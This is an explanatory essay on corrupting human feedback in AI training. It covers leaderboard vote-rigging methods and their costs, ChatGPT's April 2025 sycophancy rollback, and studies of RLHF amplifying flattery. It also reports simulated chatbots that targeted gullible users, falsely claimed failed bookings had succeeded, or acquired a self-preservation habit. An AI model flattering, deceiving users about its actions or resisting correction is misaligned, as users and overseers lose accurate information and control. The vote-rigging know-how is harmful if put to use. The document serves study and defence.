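Which approach fits someone who wants a chatbot to repeat one false claim? Strategyproofness fits badly, because such a person, like the saboteur who picks the worst answer, already reports what she wants, even if she knows perfectly well that the claim is false. A strategyproof rule would encourage her to go on doing so. (A rule that asked users which reply was more accurate, and could check their answers, would be another matter.)

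Robust learning describes her better, since it makes no assumption about what she wants. But its usual guarantee only limits the loss in average reward over all the questions that people ask, so an attack on a rare topic can succeed completely without violating it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and one question in a million is about the village dentist, a model that slanders him every time lowers the average reward by at most a millionth.

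Methods that throw out unusual ratings can also fail when the attacker supplies most of the ratings on a subject. If 200 of the 220 ratings are the attacker's, the 20 honest ones look unusual and may be thrown out. The developer would need to limit the attacker's share of the ratings on each subject, which is hard because there are many subjects and most have few ratings.

Counting people instead of ratings would help more. If each account got one vote on a claim, the attacker's 200 votes would count as one, and the 20 honest users would outvote her. The company could also ignore votes on replies that the user had dictated, since those votes are weak evidence of what the chatbot should tell other people. An attacker could get past the first measure with 200 accounts, and might get past the second by disguising her instructions. If the votes concern a factual claim rather than a matter of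 taste, the company can also check whether it is true before training on them.

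## Rigged votes on chatbot leaderboards

An attacker who can open many accounts can also try to push a chatbot up a public ranking. The best-known ranking began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Several teams have shown in simulations that false votes could raise a model's rank, but nobody has confirmed a case on the live site. A false vote changes only the model's rank, unless a developer later trains on that vote.

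### From anonymous votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it without showing their names. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then do the names appear. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together, much as a developer does when building a reward model, except that Arena gives a score to each model and not to each answer. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

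1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, but one with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4%. When two models are that close, very few votes can decide which ranks higher. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that deleting two of 57,477 votes changed the top model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. They had searched for the most influential votes, and the top two models were both versions of GPT-4, so two false votes would usually have less effect.

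Arena fits all the scores together, so a model's position also depends on votes between other models. Suppose each pair among models A, B and C has been compared 100 times. B has beaten A by 52 votes to 48, and A and B have each beaten C by 70 to 30, so B ranks first. If someone who wants A to win adds ten votes for C over B, B's score falls and A takes first place without any new votes on A. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, which Bradley-Terry scores implicitly follow.

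### What a high rank is worth

Fleisig and colleagues point out that these rankings influence which models people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets, and eventually its revenue. Ranking models has also become a business. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, put Arena's valuation at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

People with no connection to an AI company can also profit from rigged votes by betting on the rankings. In January 2025, Mousterou (2025) noted that the betting site Polymarket was using the Arena ranking to settle a bet on the month's top model, with Gemini the favourite at 83%. Another Polymarket bet depends on which company leads the text ranking at noon, New York time, on 31 December 2026. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* explains why such bets encourage rigging. Suppose a share costs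 20 cents and pays $1 if a certain company comes top. A bettor buys 10,000 shares for $2,000, then rigs enough votes to raise the company's chance from 20% to 70%. Her expected payout rises from $2,000 to $7,000. The false votes only have to count until noon, and Arena could delete them the next day without affecting her winnings. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the arithmetic is correct.

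### How many false votes it would take

Someone rigging votes first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. Asking "Who are you?" usually works, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. The researchers therefore sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell whether an answer came from a particular model more than 95% of the time.

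They then added false votes to a copy of Arena's voting records. The simulated attacker voted only when the classifier detected the favoured model, which appeared in about one in 65 comparisons.

| Move up the ranking | False votes | Prompts the attacker had to submit |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made the attack more efficient by voting on every pair, including those without the favoured model. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the favoured model. The ten-place gain assumed that the attacker could identify every model. When half the comparisons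 stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places. They claim in the abstract that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's rank, which is plausible for a move of about one place between models with similar scores.

Neither team cast false votes on the live site, but Min and colleagues tested their classifier on real answers from Arena, and it correctly identified the model for 328 of 360. Identifying models therefore seems practical. The number of votes an attacker would need today is less certain, because the live site has different models, more votes and defences that the simulations left out.

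Fleisig and colleagues later showed that a rigger can raise her favourite model's rank simply by voting for it when it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models shown. In tests on about 100,000 public votes, adding 2,000 or fewer rigged votes often raised a model two or three places, and adding up to 10,000 raised some models by as many as 15.

They also found a way to influence the ranking with honest votes. If a model is unusually good at Amharic, its supporters can write all their prompts in Amharic and choose the better answer each time. The ranking then gives too much weight to Amharic. A rule that rewarded honest voting would not prevent this, because the supporters are manipulating the choice of prompts.

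### The search for a real case

In a note published with Huang and colleagues' study in January 2025, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. The closest thing to a confession since then comes from an anonymous forum user, who claimed to have voted with a script and won money on two bets about the ranking. Readers of the post estimated the winnings at $10,000 to $15,000. The operators replied that a script would not evade their defences, and the post was removed, apparently at their request. They don't seem to have said whether they had found and blocked these votes, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

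If it is true, people clearly reported something other than their own judgement. But they did so to win a bet, and nothing suggests that their votes changed a trained model. No operator, developer or outside researcher appears to have confirmed a rigging campaign on the live site in 2025 or 2026. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that none took place, since only Arena can see which accounts cast which votes, and a company whose business depends on trust in its rankings has little reason to publicize a successful fraud.

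### Sincere votes for carefully chosen entries

The best-documented disputes about Arena concern how developers choose their entries, not false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model under code names and could then publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

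Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points each, overlapped. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 21 points too high. It would appear to win 53% of its comparisons with an equally good model instead of 50%.

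Arena itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several versions if there was capacity. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

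Meta caused a separate row in April 2025 by entering a different version of its Maverick model from the one people could download. Its launch announcement for Llama 4 advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for this "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the entry tended to give longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AiNews reported that the downloadable version later ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

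Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Arena did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Nobody has shown that the votes were insincere. Visitors apparently liked the long, lively answers, and a strategyproof rule would have recorded that preference accurately. The remedy was to require developers to enter the model they release.

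Fleisig and colleagues describe a more hostile use of entries that works even when every voter is honest. A developer could add copies of a model that its own model beats easily but its rivals don't. In their tests, adding ten copies usually raised the developer's model by one to seven places, and one model rose from 19th to 4th.

### Whether a rigged vote reaches a trained model

Meta's experimental entry shows that a developer will shape a model to please Arena's voters, but not that it trained on their votes. A company can use the votes in at least three ways:

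- It can choose which finished version to release. A rigged vote could then affect which model the public gets, without changing how any model behaves.
- It can collect the prompts to learn what people ask. A developer whose model runs on its own servers sees every prompt that Arena sends there, but the prompt arrives before the visitor has voted.
- It can fit a reward model to the votes themselves. Only this would bring a rigged vote directly into RLHF.

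Developers certainly could train reward models on these votes. Arena has published a dataset of more than 100,000 votes, and Singh and colleagues report that some developers can request a fifth of the data on their own models, including people's preferences. It is less clear whether the leading companies do train reward models on the votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* says that "each vote has shaped real-world AI performance and development", but this could refer to any of the three uses.

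Singh and colleagues showed that Arena data is useful for training. When they raised its share of a model's training examples from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. But they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model would learn from the votes. Arena objected that ArenaHard can't show how human voters would have reacted, because it uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge.

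If a developer trained a reward model on Arena votes, the training data would include rigged votes unless a filter removed them first. Someone rigging votes has a reason to reuse the prompts that make their favourite model easiest to recognise, so their votes might dominate the data on a few odd questions, as false ratings can on an obscure subject. Their votes would also all favour that model's style, and the reward model might learn to prefer that model's habitual phrases. None of the rigging studies tested this by training a model on the false votes.

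### Voters who care only about the rank

Arena voters are supposed to choose the better answer, but someone who has bet on model A will vote for it whenever that raises its rank, whichever answer she prefers. The only way to remove her reason to lie is to make A's rank independent of her votes. Since anybody might have bet on any model, a ranking rule that removed this incentive for everyone would have to ignore all the votes.

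Arena could at least stop her from helping A with votes about other models by counting only the votes between A and B when it decides which of them ranks higher. But it now has about 300 models, which make 44,850 pairs, so three million votes would give each pair an average of only about 67. The results could also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

A rigger can also vote hundreds of times from many accounts, which strategyproofness doesn't cover. Arena's practical defence is to make this expensive. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users before Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, and it then began adding logins and further tests to keep out bots. They describe the cost of an attack as

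(accounts × price per account) + (prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of the classifier

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and spends about $440, nearly all of it on the classifier. If Arena allowed 100 prompts per account and each fake account cost $1, the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first would require 450 accounts, adding $450. If Arena also rejected repeated prompts, Huang and colleagues estimate that each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, or $99,000 in total. That estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen.

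Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can get around this by voting with the majority on some pairs, but this slows the attack. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on existing scores, was below 30%. Their attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also discard honest votes for a weak model that had given the better answer.

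## ChatGPT's turn to flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so eager to please that the company withdrew the update within days. This is the best-documented failure of training on user feedback, and no one has shown that it involved rigged votes. Researchers have since explained how honest ratings can make a model more sycophantic, and have shown in simulations that a model can learn to exploit the people who rate it.

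### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

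OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage.

In its second account, OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably made the shift larger.

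A new signal can do this even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the thumbs get 20% of the weight, the frank reply wins by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If thumbs ratings get 40% of the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. OpenAI has not published the real weights. Its accounts don't report a test that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

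OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on the standard tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response, which it had measured partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. Users' taste for agreeable replies, which may have distorted the training, therefore also helped the model pass the user test.

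Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction. None of these measures is aimed at dishonest ratings.

### No sign of dishonest thumbs

Neither account suggests that users were gaming the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was best placed to notice a coordinated campaign and had a reason to mention one, since blaming trolls, as Microsoft did after Tay, is less embarrassing than admitting a bad decision. OpenAI didn't mention one, which is fairly good evidence that it found none, though a few users could still have rated responses dishonestly.

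*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people wrote about ChatGPT's flattery. Many thought OpenAI had made the model agreeable on purpose, to keep users engaged and attract subscribers. About 0.05% of the discussion blamed RLHF. Some people blamed users, or thought users' behaviour had collectively shaped the model, but that could be true even if every rating was honest, since people who gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up presumably liked it.

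### How a slight preference grows in training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief the user expressed. In one of its test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes.

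Suppose the model can agree, correct the user gently or correct the user bluntly. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the gentle correction 55% of the time, and to the blunt one 65% of the time. They might like its supportive tone or share the misconception, but they aren't lying. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into gaps in reward:

- agreeing over gentle: ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20
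- agreeing over blunt: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

If the blunt correction scores 0, the gentle one scores 0.42 and the agreeing answer 0.62.

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by

e^(β × reward)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here β is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger β and stronger optimisation.

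| Answer | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 0.62 | 20% | 27% | 55% | 79% |
| Corrects gently | 0.42 | 40% | 44% | 40% | 21% |
| Corrects bluntly | 0 | 40% | 29% | 5% | under 1% |

Raters preferred the false answer to the gentle correction by only 55 to 45. After strong optimisation, the model gives the false answer nearly four times as often as the gentle correction.

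Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Agreement increases exactly when, in the starting model, it has a positive covariance with e^(β × reward), which means that agreeing answers tend to have higher values of that quantity than the rest. If every answer either agrees or doesn't, the increase is

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

where

- p is the starting probability of agreeing;
- M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers;
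- M₀ is the same average over correcting answers;
- M is the average over all answers.

In the example, with β at 5, the increase is 0.2 × 0.8 × (22.1 − 4.5) / 8.1, or about 0.35, which takes agreement from 20% to 55%. The same training would have changed a model more confident in the facts by less, raising a 1% chance of agreeing to only about 5%.

When optimisation is very weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this gap. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the gap equals the average log-odds in those comparisons, which here is (0.20 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.41.

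However, the averages can mislead a developer. Suppose all corrections score 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the rest are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons but have an average reward of −0.09, because the formula gives the absurd answers a very low reward. Extremely weak training would make the model agree slightly less often. But with β at 1, agreement would rise from 20% to 25%, because training mostly removes the absurd answers and favours the other agreeing ones.

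Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down rate replies to their own prompts, while a paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's question.

### A penalty for agreeing

To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief:

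penalty = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the muscle example, with β at 5, the penalty is 0.32. The model then agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training, but it corrects more gently than before. It gives gentle corrections 71% of the time and blunt ones 9% of the time. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

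The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was there at the start. It also requires the developer to detect agreement reliably and to know which beliefs are false. A developer who knew that could reward accuracy directly. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

They tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

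Next they had another model produce several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model had scored it higher, and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of reply, and the reward models may have given higher scores partly for a more encouraging style. One of the prompts also asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a false belief.

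### When good answers share a bad habit

Training can also strengthen a habit that raters don't like. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small model to give two kinds of answer whenever a prompt contained the words "can you": good answers that mentioned AI and poor answers that didn't. Raters who chose the better answer would usually choose one that mentioned AI, so their choices would suggest that they liked mentions of AI even if they didn't.

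The researchers used GPT-4.1 instead of human raters to rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, then paired the best answer with the worst. In 41% of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. Yet when GPT-4.1 compared otherwise similar answers, it preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time. A reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one that mentioned AI 77% of the time.

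Two common training methods then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues repeated the 16-answer test with nine other habits, including promoting Nike, making sexist claims and seeking to preserve the model. All nine became more common.

The effect depends on how closely the habit is linked to quality. When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than those that didn't, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, it didn't raise the share at all. The tainted comparisons could also affect models that had never learned the habit. After training on them, one such model went from mentioning AI in 10% of answers to 21%, and another from 11% to 15%.

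Two existing reward model designs meant to resist such errors limited the habit to 59% and 67% of answers, but the answers improved much less. Collecting new comparisons and retraining several times also helped, but had a similar drawback.

The researchers gave the model this habit, and their results don't require it to have planned to corrupt its own training, although the term "tampering" suggests such a plan. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether this would happen in ordinary training. If it did, combining the ratings differently would not help, because honest raters would nearly all favour the same answers. Asking them to compare answers that differ only in the suspected habit might help, since GPT-4.1 favoured answers without the word when little else differed, but the developer would first have to suspect the habit.

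### Models that learn whom to please

A model can learn to flatter only the users who reward flattery. Five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them, and the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It identified them from background details, such as signs that they were gullible.

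In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Adding ordinary safety data to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

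Williams and colleagues list hostile users as one possible source of this kind of feedback. But people can also reward harmful behaviour without hostile intent. They may like validation, judge a reply before its consequences appear, or not see what the chatbot has done. Paid raters are harder for the model to target than users, because it normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

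In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't tell users apart. They trained another small model on simulated users' emotional reactions and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Training raised that figure by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation, and did not raise it when there were no such users.

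Asking for honesty made little difference. Support rose by 11 points for posters at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the results resembled those of Williams and colleagues' experiment. The model supported at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

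The main weakness of both experiments is that language models simulated the users, so the researchers partly decided what users would reward. The experiments show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real users give it.

### A disputed experiment with human judges

As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In that paper, Wen and colleagues reported that training made a model better at convincing human judges that its answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. This would matter a great deal if ordinary RLHF with paid raters had the same effect.

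Critics who examined the code found serious problems in one of the two tasks, which was to answer questions about a long story. The software cut the story so short that about 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being correct. When the critics gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and improved the instructions, accuracy rose above 70% and they saw no sign that the model was learning to mislead.

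Wen and colleagues replied that real raters often lack the time to check a long source, and that they had limited the reward model to imitate this. This reasonably explains why the reward model lacked the story, but not why the model being trained had to answer without the relevant passage. They said that cutting long texts is common in training software. The critics re-ran only one version of one task and did not repeat the tests with human judges, so their results don't rule out that RLHF teaches models to mislead paid raters, but they leave that claim with much weaker support. The critics accept that training on user feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The evidence supports little more than the statement in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that methods such as RLHF "may reward models for manipulating users".

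### Whether a strategyproof rule would have helped

These cases support a sceptical view of the research on strategic raters. The best-documented failures of feedback training don't require dishonest raters, and a strategyproof rule would have accepted the same ratings. Suppose that 55 of 100 raters honestly prefer the false answer about muscle to the gentle correction. A majority vote picks the false answer every time, while following one rater chosen at random picks it 55% of the time. The random choice does better here only because it picks each answer in proportion to its support.

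Strategyproofness also takes people's preferences as given. OpenAI's problem was that users liked replies that weren't good for them. In the booking experiment, the users would have disliked the reply if they had known the truth. Tests for sycophancy, feedback collected after the consequences are known, and checks on what the chatbot did address these problems more directly than a new voting rule would.

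But strategic misreporting may be rare partly because few people with an agenda have been able to try it. Contractors have too little knowledge of the training and too little control over it to use most of the lies the theory describes. So the lack of known cases among contractors doesn't show how people would behave if they had more influence.

This reply is weaker for ordinary users. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, and those who cared about its politics could use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons like anyone else, yet no campaign to game the ratings has come to light. Researchers may not have looked very hard, though. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which reports the MIT experiment with an attacker who could only vote, describes deliberate manipulation of this kind as "under-explored".

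The reply is stronger for forms of feedback that companies have not yet introduced. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to use "broader, democratic feedback" to shape ChatGPT's default behaviour. That could give organised groups, who would have far more reason to exaggerate than a contractor paid by the hour, a say in how the model treats subjects they care about.

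## Raters who have no settled preference to misreport

People can only misreport a preference they have. The theory assumes that raters have one. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues give each rater one fixed reward function. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no stable preference, in which case some training labels are neither honest nor dishonest.

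### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. He called these answers non-attitudes because people without an opinion had answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they choose differently, for example, when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

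Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM. Its 1,500 participants scored chatbot replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one rater had scored nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%), and in 44 of those 136 the prompt, reply and model were identical. The researchers read these 44 cases and judged why the scores differed in each.

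| Kind of response | Example | One rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Error in the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection | 63 and 85 | 1 |

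The counts depend on the researchers' interpretation. They put all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk in the top row because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. The 44 cases also exclude everyone who gave the same reply similar scores, so they don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general.

Some of the repeats may also have been shown together. After the opening message, PRISM showed raters two replies from the same model at once, and a model thanked for its advice may well produce the same sentence twice. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit a rater who scored one copy and left the other slider in the middle.

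Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure can't come from the 683 pairs, because only about a quarter of the raters had any inconsistent pair among those pairs. It seems to come from a wider search that found about 44,000 pairs. PRISM's raters scored up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, and those replies alone yield roughly 42,000 pairs. Much of the apparent inconsistency may therefore be people liking one reply to the same prompt better than another.

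### The same request in different words

The evidence on wording is cleaner. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The rate was 5% for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

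Whether two prompts are equivalent is a matter of judgement. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks how to maximise power output, which some raters may have read as an engineering question. The two Goldman Sachs questions are harmless on any reading, so their low rate is little evidence of how much wording matters on sensitive subjects. That leaves two pairs of prompts, too few to support a general estimate.

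### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme they then calculated

variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random

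A low ratio is supposed to indicate a settled view of the theme. Suppose a careful rater scores five prompts about weapons 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because they range from a history question to a request for a bomb. The variance is 800, and if her other ratings are equally spread out, her ratio is 1. A second rater has the same spread overall but thinks anything about weapons is dangerous, so he scores them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. The variance is 10 and his ratio is about 0.01. By this measure, he is far more consistent, though he has paid less attention to what each prompt asks. This matters because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful.

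The same problem could explain the main finding, that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable raters are more permissive. But people who react to the subject alone would have both low ratios and high scores.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated small panels, drawing five raters at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. The paper's headline figure is 18.6%, which seems to include another 11 prompts whose verdict changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms contains many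 borderline prompts, on which a small shift can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered ratings, and say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

The researchers argue that the raters were not simply careless, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompt. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different people.

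### Defending a choice they hadn't made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters know their own choices. He recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public training dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the reply the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

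Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people caught 13%. Wu used language models to sort the reasons people gave, then checked the results by hand.

| Reason given after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Too vague to trace to either reply | 35.5% |
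| Fitted the reply they had rejected | 21% |
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |

One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% who didn't object include nine participants who described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it. The page showed only one reply, so participants had to rely on memory. The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the recorded label was still the participant's own. The experiment shows that people can't reliably vouch for a choice moments later, but it doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

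Wu's participants were willing to endorse what a page told them they had chosen, which casts some doubt on asking people whether they stand by their views. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after nearly two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Some 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though the true figure may be lower given Wu's result. 47% of the returning raters edited their statement when they had the chance, but most of the edits were small, which suggests that people's general wishes are fairly stable.

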